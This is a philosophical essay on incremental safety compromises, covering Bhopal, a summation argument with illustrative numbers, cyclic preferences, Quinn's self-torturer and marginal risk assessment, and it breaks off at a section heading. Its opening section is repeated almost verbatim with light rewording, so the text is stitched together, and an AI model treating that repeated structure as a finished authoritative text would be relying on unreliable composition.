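# Safety compromises that are acceptable one by one and catastrophic together

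## What has to go wrong for good steps to make a bad sequence

An organization or a person can weaken safety measures a little at a time, with a decent reason for each change, and end up in a situation they would have refused at the start. Philosophers and economists treat this as a *dynamic choice* problem, which arises because people make choices one after another instead of all at once.

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, went through such a sequence in 1984. It stored methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid. A refrigeration unit kept the liquid cold, and a scrubber and a flare were meant to neutralise or burn any gas that escaped. Demand for pesticide had collapsed, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July its managers received orders to prepare it for sale. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), staff drained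 the refrigeration unit because another part of the plant needed the coolant. The flare went out of action about three months before the accident, and staff turned off the scrubber about three weeks before. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC’s Report*, a campaign page that quotes the company's own investigation, dates the loss of refrigeration to June. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank holding some forty tons of the liquid, the mixture heated up, and gas escaped over the city. About 3,800 people died immediately.

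Broughton does not report how the managers weighed each change, and they may not have weighed every one. But it is easy to see why the changes appealed to them. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* lists the refrigeration among the things management cut back in a plant that was losing money, along with staffing, pay and training. After each safeguard was removed, the plant ran for weeks or months without a disaster.

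The *safety margin* is the distance between the way people run a system and the point at which it fails badly. A *step* is one in a sequence of decisions to relax safeguards. An agent *prefers* one state to another if it ranks that state higher after weighing everything it cares about. A step is *locally preferred* if the agent, considering only that step, prefers it to staying put. Preferences are *transitive* if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The *baseline* is the state against which someone measures a step's added risk, such as the plant as its engineers designed it or as it stood last week. A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices in order, with a fork for each decision and an outcome at the end of each branch.

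### The summation argument

Suppose that one agent makes all the decisions. Call the starting state 0 and the state after k steps k. The agent has a single ranking of these states, which never changes, and u(k) is the value it puts on state k, with savings and risks both counted. At every step it correctly finds that u(k+1) is greater than u(k). Then:

u(n) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(n) − u(n−1)] > 0

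Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, leaving the final value minus the initial one. Every bracket is positive, so the total is positive too, and the final state cannot be a disaster by the agent's own standards. This holds regardless of the number or size of the steps. For example, a thousand steps worth 0.01 each leave the agent 10 better off.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that at a plant like Bhopal each safeguard costs 10 a year to run, a disaster costs 10,000, and removing each safeguard multiplies the yearly chance of disaster by ten.

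| State | Yearly chance of disaster | Saving | Expected loss | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: all safeguards on | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1: refrigeration off | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2: flare off too | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3: scrubber off too | 1 in 100 | 30 | 100 | −70 |

The three steps are worth +9.1, +1 and −80, which sum to −69.9. The whole sequence is bad, and so at least one step in it has to be bad. Here it is the last one, and an agent who did the sums correctly would stop at state 2. (That agent could still be unlucky, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 remains. The argument rules out bad bets, and a good bet can lose.)

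So if every step really did look worth taking, and the end really is a disaster, at least one of the assumptions has failed.

### Which assumption failed

Preferences may be *cyclic*, meaning that every option is worse than some other. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), describes a man who owns a computer of type C and has $100 to spend. He prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, each by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. After three swaps, each of which he wanted, he has the computer he began with and $97. No numbers can represent his ranking, since the number for A would have to be greater than itself, so there are no values to add up. The best-known case is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current. Andreou has argued that pollution can have this structure even in a community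 with no conflicts of interest, if the community values both its health and luxuries whose production slowly damages that health.

A ranking can also have gaps, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. John Broome's example is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose there is such a gap between obeying God and saving Isaac. Abraham can then defensibly set out for the mountain, defensibly turn back at its foot, and end up worse off than if he had stayed at home, because his son no longer trusts him. He had no decisive reason against either step, though he did not prefer either to its alternative. Much institutional drift may be like this, made up of changes that nobody positively favoured or could show to be wrong.

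More often, I suspect many readers will feel, people simply miss a cost.

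## What has to go wrong for good steps to make a bad sequence

An organization or a person can weaken safety measures a little at a time, with a decent reason for each change, and end up in a condition they would have rejected at the start. Philosophers and economists treat this as a *dynamic choice* problem, which arises because people make choices one after another instead of all at once.

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, went through such a sequence in 1984. It stored methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid. A refrigeration unit kept the liquid cold, a scrubber could neutralise escaping gas, and a flare could burn it. Demand for pesticide had fallen, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that staff drained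 the refrigeration unit to use the coolant elsewhere in the plant. The flare went out of action about three months before the accident, and staff turned off the scrubber about three weeks before. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC’s Report*, a campaign page that quotes the company's own investigation, dates the loss of refrigeration to June. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank holding some forty tons of the liquid, the mixture heated up, and gas escaped over the city. About 3,800 people died immediately.

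Broughton does not report how the managers weighed each change, and they may not have weighed every one. But the appeal of the changes is easy to see. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* lists refrigeration, staffing, pay and training among the things that management cut back in a plant that was losing money. After each safeguard was lost, the plant kept running for weeks or months without a disaster.

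The *safety margin* is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it fails badly. A *step* is one decision in a sequence to relax a safeguard. An agent *prefers* one state to another if it ranks that state higher after weighing everything it cares about. A step is *locally preferred* if the agent prefers it to staying put when considering only that step. Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The *baseline* is the state against which someone measures a step's added risk, such as a plant's original design or its condition last week. A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices in order, with a fork for each decision and an outcome at the end of each branch.

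### The summation argument

Suppose that one agent makes all the decisions. Call the starting state 0 and the state after k steps k. The agent has a single ranking of these states, which never changes, and u(k) is the value it puts on state k, counting both savings and risks. At every step it correctly finds that u(k+1) is greater than u(k). Then:

u(n) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(n) − u(n−1)] > 0

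Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Every bracket is positive, so the total is positive too, and the final state cannot be a disaster by that agent's own standards. This holds for any number of steps of any size. For example, a thousand steps worth 0.01 each leave the agent 10 better off.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that at a plant like Bhopal each safeguard costs 10 a year to run, a disaster costs 10,000, and removing each safeguard multiplies the yearly chance of disaster by ten.

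| State | Yearly chance of disaster | Saving | Expected loss | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: all safeguards on | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1: refrigeration off | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2: flare off too | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3: scrubber off too | 1 in 100 | 30 | 100 | −70 |

The steps are worth +9.1, +1 and −80, which sum to −69.9. Since the whole sequence is bad, at least one step in it has to be bad. Here it is the last, and an agent who did the sums correctly would stop at state 2. (That agent could still be unlucky, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 remains. The argument rules out bad bets, and a good bet can lose.)

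So if every step really did look worth taking, and the end really is a disaster, at least one of the assumptions has failed.

### Which assumption failed

Preferences may be *cyclic*, running in a circle so that every option is worse than some other. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), describes a man who owns a computer of type C and has $100 to spend. He prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, in each case by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. After three swaps, each of which he wanted, he has the type of computer he began with and $97. No numbers can represent his ranking, since u(A) would have to be greater than itself, so there are no utilities to add up. The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current, also has cyclic preferences. Andreou argues that pollution can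 arise this way even in a community with no conflicts of interest, if it values both its health and luxuries whose production slowly damages that health.

A ranking can also have gaps, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. The philosopher John Broome's example is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If there is such a gap between obeying God and saving Isaac, Abraham can defensibly set out for the mountain and defensibly turn back at its foot. He then ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home, because he has damaged the trust between him and Isaac. He had no decisive reason against the steps he took, though he did not prefer them.

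Often someone has simply missed a downside. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a case from February 2026. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he put the new site into the same setup as an existing course platform, against the agent's advice. He let the agent make changes without reviewing its plans himself. Then he let it run a command that deletes everything listed in a setup file, which by then included the live platform. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups he could see. Amazon restored the data a day later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev puts more of the blame on having delegated the review. Both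 can be right, since the laptop setup introduced the error and the earlier steps had removed the checks that might have caught it. Grigorev's preferences never changed, but he had misjudged the value of the later states, and he went back to reviewing the plans himself once he realized this.

Some steps are so small that no one examines them. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) points out that busy people may reasonably ignore each of a series of small legal changes, and so never consider their combined effect.

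Baselines cause subtler errors. Measuring each step from the current state is sound in itself, and the brackets in the sum do the same, but it causes harm under a rule such as "accept any step that adds no more than a tenth to the present risk". The permitted increase then grows along with the risk, which can reach nearly eleven times its original level after 25 steps and 117 times after 50. An out-of-date baseline also misleads. Suppose someone assesses the removal of each safeguard in the table as if the other two were still working. Each removal appears to add 0.9 in expected loss and save 10, so removing all three appears to gain 27.3. It actually produces a net loss of 69.9, because the safeguards backed each other up.

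Preferences or standards may shift along the way. A worker plans to save for retirement, but each month she prefers to spend the money and start saving the next month. Organisations can shift too, as NASA's standards did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Volokh, in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, describes one way this happens in politics. Where no handgun ban exists, a total handgun ban looks like a large step. Once small, cheap handguns are banned, a ban on all firearms becomes an option, and the total handgun ban becomes the moderate choice. When the ranking changes between steps, each bracket in the sum uses a different u, so the middle terms no longer cancel. The final state may even be acceptable under the last ranking, in which case nobody inside the organisation regrets it.

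Finally, the costs may fall on others. Most of the people who died immediately in Bhopal lived in the poor settlement next to the plant. Union Carbide, the American parent company, settled for $470 million, and its shares rose 7% on the news. Broughton writes that if it had paid at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestosis victims, the liability would have exceeded the $10 billion that the company was worth and insured for. That is more than twenty times what it paid. A company that counts only what it will have to pay can therefore calculate correctly and still cause a catastrophe. If it pays a twentieth of the cost of a disaster in the table, the third step changes from a loss of 80 to a gain of 5.5.

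An institution also usually consists of more than one agent. Imagine three managers voting on whether to keep two safeguards (state 0), relax one (state 1) or relax both (state 2). The first wants to relax as much as possible and ranks the states 2, 1, 0. The second would relax one safeguard but no more, and ranks them 1, 0, 2. The third thinks half-protection is a waste of money and ranks them 0, 2, 1. They vote two to one to move from 0 to 1, and two to one to move from 1 to 2, though two of the three prefer 0 to 2. This happens even though each manager's own ranking is transitive. According to Volokh, such slippage is unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time and have *single-peaked* preferences (each has one favourite point on the line and likes options less the farther they lie from it), because an option that is unpopular now will then stay unpopular. The third manager's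 preferences are not single-peaked, since they rank both extremes above the middle.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The damage done by shifting preferences depends on how the agent chooses. For example, suppose a manager has two safeguards and two meetings. The numbers are the values she gives the outcomes at the start.

```
First meeting
 ├─ keep both safeguards                    0
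 └─ relax one → Second meeting
                 ├─ stop there            +10
                 └─ relax the other       −70
```

By the second meeting a deadline will have changed her ranking, and she will prefer relaxing the other safeguard to stopping.

A *myopic* chooser takes the best next step without considering later ones. She relaxes one safeguard because +10 beats 0, then relaxes the other because doing so looks better by then, and ends at −70. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and takes the best option given that prediction. She sees that if she relaxes one safeguard she will later relax the other, so her choice at the first meeting is between 0 and −70, and she keeps both. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best overall plan, which is to relax one safeguard and stop. She ends at +10 because she keeps to the plan at the second meeting, even though relaxing the other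 safeguard looks better by then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates sophisticated choice with Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to change what he wants and so has himself tied to the mast. The entry also describes a naive chooser, who starts on the path that is best overall and assumes she will follow it to the end. In this tree, the naive manager plans to stop after giving up one safeguard but keeps going, and reaches the same outcome as the myopic manager.

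Resoluteness gets the best result here, but philosophers dispute whether it is available. The same entry argues that choosing against one's all-things-considered preference hardly makes sense, and that Ulysses does not meet the conditions for resoluteness because his attitudes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice reports the contrary view of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who counts such temptations among the cases where a rational planner keeps to the plan.

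### Slippery slopes, and margins that really were too wide

Critics often accuse people who worry about small relaxations of the slippery-slope fallacy. The fallacy is to reject a first step because one can imagine a terrible last one, without explaining how the first makes the last more likely. Volokh insists on that explanation. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. With registration, the government would know which houses to search, and the police might have legal grounds to search them.

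The same standard applies to the summation argument. A manager at state 0 in the table cannot justify refusing state 1 just by pointing out that state 3 is terrible. She also has to explain why the people at state 2 will overlook the loss of 80 in the next step. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* notes that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require justification, and the reason given for the first step may also support the later ones. At Bhopal, "the plant is losing money" would have worked equally well as a reason for cutting any of the safeguards.

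Refusing also has a downside. People block a worthwhile change because they fear what will follow, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. The sophisticated manager does this when she settles for 0 although the tree had an outcome worth +10.

Sometimes a safeguard should be removed, because engineers set wide margins when they know little and ought to revise them as they learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 a year, and that without it the yearly chance of a disaster costing 10,000 is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, with equal probability. The expected yearly loss without the safeguard is 50.5, so it is worth keeping. If a good test then establishes that the chance is 1 in 10,000, the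 expected loss falls to 1 and the safeguard should go. This is learning rather than drift because the agent could have written down the rule for removing the safeguard before the test, and would have endorsed it then.

An uneventful record is much weaker evidence than a test. If the same plant runs for ten years with the safeguard off and has no accident, the probability that the higher risk is the true one falls only from 50% to 47.5%, because even at that risk there is about a 90% chance of ten years without an accident. The expected loss is still about 48 a year, nearly five times the cost of the safeguard.

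## The puzzle of the self-torturer

The summation argument does not apply to cyclic preferences because there are no numbers to add. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man whose preferences are cyclic even though each one looks sensible. This makes them harder to dismiss than the preferences of the man who swaps three computers in a circle for no apparent reason.

The self-torturer agrees to wear, for life, a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000. Each week he may either leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he easily feels the difference between settings far apart. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was, so he knows how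 they feel. If he reaches 1000, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

The philosopher Stephen White notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) that the self-torturer's pain can ruin his life without being extreme at any one moment, because it never lets up. White feels a milder version of the same temptation when he passes a doughnut shop, because one more doughnut will make practically no difference to his weight, however many he has already eaten. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore describes an official who has to order people to cut their carbon emissions. She would always rather order one person fewer, but she does not want to end up ordering nobody.

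### From five premises to a contradiction

1. At every setting below 1000, the self-torturer is able to advance one step and stop there.
2. At every setting below 1000, he prefers stopping one step higher to stopping where he is.
3. He prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1000.
4. One should never stop at an option when a preferred one is available.
5. He may stop at one setting at least.

At any setting from 0 to 999, the next one up is available (premise 1) and he prefers it (premise 2), so he should not stop there (premise 4). Premise 4 also rules out stopping at 1000, because 0 was available when he began and he prefers 0 to 1000 (premise 3). This rules out all 1,001 settings, which contradicts premise 5.

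Reading "available" as "still available now" avoids the contradiction. The self-torturer cannot return to setting 0 once he has left it, so the rule does not forbid stopping at 1000. The rule is then consistent, but anyone who follows it ends up in agony.

Quinn also rules out the easy solutions. The self-torturer is fully informed and has the willpower to stop. Telling him to get better preferences doesn't help, because the question is how he should act on the ones he has. Quinn himself gives up premise 4 and says the self-torturer should stick to a reasonable plan made at the start.

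### What is wrong with preferring in a circle

Standard decision theorists reject the combination of premises 2 and 3. They usually argue that preferences must be transitive because other people can exploit anyone whose preferences are not, as happened to the man who paid for three swaps and got his old type of computer back. The self-torturer would likewise give up everything he had earned, plus a small fee, to go from setting 1000 back to 0 and start again.

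The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh doubts that this has to be irrational. In his view, the man gets what he prefers at every choice, and preferences like his simply lead to a bad end. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that if the man could choose just once from the whole dial, he would never pick 1000, yet following his preferences pair by pair takes him there. So even if cyclic preferences break no rule, he needs something besides them to guide him.

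Tenenbaum and Raffman also think that standard theorists owe an explanation of what is wrong with preferences that most people seem to share. Suppose the self-torturer forgets each advance after making it, attributes the pain to an old injury, and expects no more offers. He too ends up at 1000, but he does not seem irrational. Similarly, suppose Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, even if he is already in as much pain as the self-torturer would be at the setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. The principle behind these cases, which they call *Non-Segmentation*, is that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may accept any one of the same offers if it comes alone. If they are right, no single ranking of the settings can settle what he should do, because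 the right choice between the same two outcomes can depend on whether the offer comes alone or in a series.

Non-Segmentation is less secure than it looks. Suppose the man has forty years to live, or about 14,600 days. A thousand steps take him from no pain to constant severe pain, so if the badness of pain adds up, the average step is as bad as fifteen days of severe pain. It would not be eccentric to turn that down for $10,000, even as a one-off offer. (A defender of the principle can deny that small increases in pain convert into days of severe pain in this way.)

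### Whether neighbouring settings feel the same

Premise 2 gets most of its appeal from the claim that neighbouring settings feel alike. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagined the self-torturer keeping records during a trial period, in which he tries the settings in various orders and describes each one every time he feels it. He describes 0 and 1000 differently, so how often he uses a given description must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, he calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. This difference is evidence that the two settings differ in pain, and he ought to take it into account.

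In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2005), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore turned this into a proof. They call the wearer Alice and describe each setting by how often she would report each level of discomfort there. Two settings feel the same if those frequencies are identical. Suppose every setting feels the same as the next. Alice reports no discomfort at 0, so she reports none at 1, therefore none at 2, and so on up to 1000, where she is supposed to be in agony. So at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different. This holds even if Alice's senses are crude, just as a meter that shows only whole kilovolts has to change from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage creeps up from zero.

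Neighbouring settings may still seem identical when she compares them directly. If she switches back and forth between 750 and 751, she might report "very great pain" half the time at each, even though she would report it 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751 when coming from 0. Or she may not remember how one setting felt well enough to distinguish it from the next. But she has to live with the pain even if she can't detect the change.

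In their illustration, moving from setting 10 to 11 gives Alice another $10,000, but she feels slight discomfort 19% of the time instead of 18%. She might reasonably accept this offer and every later one on the same grounds. Premise 2 could therefore hold even though the steps do make a difference.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice would then be using a shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect, people often ignore that respect and decide based on the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky got experimental subjects to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A this way. Suppose an employer scores three applicants, cares most about intelligence, and ignores differences of one point.

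| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z, both on experience. But Z beats X because they differ by two points in intelligence, which is enough to count. Alice reasons the same way about the dial. She ignores the pain at every step because adjacent settings are similarly painful, and it decides her choice only when she compares settings far apart.

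They suggest that she compare every setting with a fixed baseline instead. For each one, she asks how much she would have to receive at 0 to be as well off as if she moved there. The answer might be $60,000 for setting 11, while for setting 749 she might be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0. She takes the settings in an order that keeps successive ones far apart, so that the shortcut does not tempt her, and stops at the one with the highest figure. (To judge settings near 0, she uses a distant baseline.)

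This method gives each setting a single number, so it would produce a transitive ranking even for someone whose preferences are cyclic. A better test is whether she gets the same order when she uses another baseline, such as 1000, and when she compares distant settings directly. Voorhoeve and Binmore concede that she may not, and that she would then have to decide which judgements she trusts more.

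Arntzenius and McCarthy add that money loses value as the self-torturer gets richer, so eventually even a slight pain outweighs another payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this point may come too late, after she has reached a setting so bad that she would give everything back. But if a single set of values applies to all the settings, then by the summation argument this cannot happen, because she cannot fall below the value of setting 0 without first taking a step that loses value. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer works only if her preferences are already cyclic, which is the point in dispute.

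### A heap of small pains

Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap. Yet anyone who keeps removing grains ends up without a heap, so some grain must make the difference, even if nobody can say which. This is the *sorites* paradox, from the Greek for heap.

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer faces a sorites, because at each step he compares a little more pain with $10,000 rather than looking for the point at which bearable pain ends. In 2016 the philosopher Luke Elson replied in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that a comparison can generate a sorites too.

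Elson starts from a precise version with made-up numbers. Each advance brings money worth 5 units, and the pain gets about a third worse with each setting. The tenth advance adds about 4.4 units of badness and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.8 and is not. The man should stop at 10, and from 16 on he is worse off than at 0. Real people's preferences are less exact, so the single best setting becomes a range in which it is unclear whether another step leaves him better or worse off. Like the claim about the grain, "the next setting is always better" sounds right at every setting but is false somewhere in that range, so premise 2 fails.

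According to Elson, the self-torturer may stop anywhere in that zone, where no setting is definitely better than another. If he stops earlier, he could definitely have done better by going on, and if he stops later, he has definitely gone too far.

Elson also argues that vagueness causes the same trouble in other projects. A shepherd wants to build a cairn by nightfall, but since one stone more or less never determines whether a pile is a cairn, he sees no point in starting yet. Suppose a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, at half an hour each, and he has ten hours. The cairn is worth 200 units to him, and the effort of placing each stone is a burden of 4 units. He should rest for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 140 units. If the number of stones in a cairn is vague, so is the time when he should start, but it does not follow that he should never start. A shepherd who has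 left it too late should give up, whereas a self-torturer who has gone too far should still stop, because every further step makes things worse.

Elson assumes that there are underlying values, however vague, and leaves aside whether the increases in pain are truly imperceptible. He admits that if they were, it would be hard to justify ever refusing the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore's proof largely answers this worry by showing that steps that all feel the same could never lead from comfort to agony. Given both replies, premise 2 has little support beyond Non-Segmentation.

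### Stopping somewhere acceptable

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept the self-torturer's preferences and reject premise 4. Many of the things people want, they argue, are *vague projects*, such as writing a good book. The book takes many sessions of work, but no particular session is necessary. A writer who reads one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon will still finish, though she will not finish if she always reasons that way. (Buying milk on the way home is different, even if there are seven shops on the route, because anyone who has passed six has to stop at the seventh.)

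Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and permits him to work on it even when something else looks better at the moment. The self-torturer's projects are to live a fairly pain-free life and to make a decent amount of money. He may stop at any setting that achieves both acceptably, and none of these settings is best. If he goes all the way to 1000, he has acted irrationally over the whole series, although no single advance was irrational. In an institution, this would mean that someone who reviewed the steps one at a time could approve every one without making a mistake.

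White objects that they do not explain when the permissions apply. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office is leaking radiation, and you could finish the article you are writing just as well at home. Typing is part of the project, but you should obviously leave. A rule that the permission lapses when the other option helps one project a great deal and harms no project noticeably would explain this case. But taking $10,000 for an increase in current that he cannot feel also fits that description, so under this rule the self-torturer would still go to 1000.

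In the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell questions whether people have vague projects at all. An interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, and it would be strange for a writer to aim for a vague level of "good enough". If so, the self-torturer simply wants less pain and more money, and has to weigh one against the other.

Andreou accepts that the self-torturer's preferences may be cyclic and still rational, but holds that they are not his only guide. People also sort options into coarse categories such as "acceptable" and "terrible". The self-torturer should not end up with something terrible when something acceptable was available, even if he preferred every step that took him there. He may stop at any setting in the best category, even if he prefers another setting to it. The categories have vague boundaries, so he will not find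 a single step that turns acceptable into terrible. But he can still stay well inside the acceptable range, and it is easier to judge settings coarsely than to rank all 1,001 of them.

### Plans, including ones that nobody made

According to many replies to Quinn, the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point and keep to it. White points out that this advice does not cover someone who makes no plan, assumes he will stop in time, and ends up at setting 1000. He has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White therefore proposes that he choose as if he had planned, advancing only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset.

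White uses a rule from the philosopher Erik Carlson to find where a reasonable plan would stop. Under this rule, the plan stops at the highest setting that the self-torturer prefers to every lower one. Suppose this is 300. He prefers 301 to 300, but he also prefers some lower setting, perhaps 120, to 301, so a plan that went to 301 would pass up something better. If he can't tell exactly which setting the rule picks, he can consider only every fiftieth setting, or use the finest spacing that gives him a definite answer.

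White's rule requires the self-torturer to count money he has already banked and pain he can no longer undo, which looks like the fallacy of honouring sunk costs. White defends the rule with the example of a promise to bring home some milk that isn't urgently needed. If the shop on your way closes early, you are excused from walking to a distant one. But if you miss it because you stopped at the pub, you have to make the walk. Stopping at the pub was not wrong in itself, but you are responsible for the evening as a whole.

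The rule applies only if the self-torturer could foresee the series at the start and nothing relevant has since changed unforeseeably. It may also stop applying once he has gone too far. White is unsure whether planning to stop at 998 is any more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999, and thinks the original plans no longer matter by then, though later ones might. An institution that discovers its drift late would be in this position. Elson's advice for this case is clearer, since it tells the self-torturer always to refuse the next step once he is past the zone.

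Portmore objects that White has not answered Quinn's question. If the man has to act on his actual preferences, and does not care about plans he might have made, it is hard to see why such plans should bind him. Portmore thinks the man should pick a setting he prefers to both 0 and 1000, resolve to stop there, and then stop. He can put off the resolution until going on without one would risk taking him too far.

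Suppose the self-torturer has resolved to stop at setting 50. Portmore grants that 51 would satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better, but argues that he isn't required to advance. He could do so on purpose only by reconsidering his resolution because of the temptation it was meant to resist. Portmore counts that as a bad response to his reasons, and holds that nobody can be required to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. Portmore defends the ban on reconsidering mainly by appealing to intuition. Tenenbaum and Raffman would ask what is so irrational about a person who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26, with more money and no noticeable extra pain.

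Portmore also considers someone who would in fact go all the way to 1000 if he started. Portmore thinks he should still start, and resolve to stop at a good setting, because he is able to stop there. A sophisticated chooser would take it as given that he would fail to stop, and so would stay at 0.

### A dial that adds risk instead of pain

Relaxing a safeguard usually adds a chance of disaster that nobody can feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking to illustrate this version of the puzzle. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Each choice is then the same as the one before, and they argue that standard theory allows only two policies, never smoking and always smoking. They find this hard to believe, since surely a person may smoke a few and then quit.

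They are right about what the theory implies. Say each cigarette gives a smoker 0.2 units of benefit and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. After 100,000 cigarettes, she has gained 20,000 units and has had a 63% chance of cancer. If that wasn't worth it, cancer must do her more than about 31,600 units of harm. The expected harm of the first cigarette was then more than 0.3 units, so that cigarette wasn't worth it either. This conclusion is less odd than it sounds, since many people would say that the parent in another of their examples should not skip the child's car seat even on one short trip.

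The self-torturer no longer has to choose between never advancing the dial and always advancing it if the value of a step changes along the way. Suppose Quinn's dial delivers no current, and stopping at setting n instead carries an n in 1,000 chance of a sudden, painless death. Being alive is worth $6 million to him, and money is worth nothing to him if he dies. Setting n is then worth (1 − n/1000) × ($6,000,000 + $10,000n).

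| Setting | Chance of death | Money if he lives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $6.0 million |
| 100 | 10% | $1 million | $6.3 million |
| 200 | 20% | $2 million | $6.4 million |
| 400 | 40% | $4 million | $6.0 million |
| 1000 | 100% | $10 million | $0 |

Every advance adds the same risk and the same payment, but the first gains him $3,990 and the one after 200 loses him $10. He should therefore stop at 200, which is also the stopping point under Carlson's rule. Gains and losses near 200 are small, so stopping ten settings too early or too late costs him only $1,000. If he is unsure how much he values his life, he has something like Elson's zone, and he loses little by stopping anywhere near the middle of it.

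Here imperceptibility no longer supports premise 2, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is real whether or not anyone notices it. But people can still ignore it. Tversky found that people use the same shortcut when they choose between gambles, and a man who treats a tenth of a percentage point as no difference will take the money 1,000 times and die. Voorhoeve and Binmore's remedy still works, since he can compare the total chance of death at each setting with the chance at 0. Andreou's categories can also apply to that total, and White's and Portmore's accounts do not depend on the kind of harm.

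Tenenbaum and Raffman's account has trouble with this dial because the man gets no warning as the risk adds up. They compare knowing when to stop with breaking off from surfing the web in time to finish a memo, which people manage without choosing the moment in advance. But someone surfing the web can look at a clock, and Quinn's self-torturer can feel that he is in pain at 600. The man on this dial feels as well at 600 as he did at 0, so he has to keep count of the total risk or choose his stopping point beforehand.

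## How marginal assessments let total risk grow

The man whose dial adds a chance of death can protect himself by comparing each setting with setting 0. Safety assessors, however, often compare a system only with its state before the latest change. The *marginal risk* of a change is the risk it adds relative to a baseline. The *total risk* is all the risk that remains after every change so far, whoever made them.

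Assessors have good reason to measure the difference in risk between two systems rather than the total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is seldom enough evidence to estimate the total, but an assessor can run both systems through the same tests. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the difference between an old process and the AI system replacing it, because an organisation often cannot find out how many mistakes either one makes.

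Older industries use both total and marginal measures of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation standard that limits the total. Under this standard, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. European transport regulators use a marginal rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. That rule is harmless even though its baseline moves, because it allows no increase in risk. Total risk can grow when a marginal rule allows each step to add a little.

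### Fifty changes that all pass

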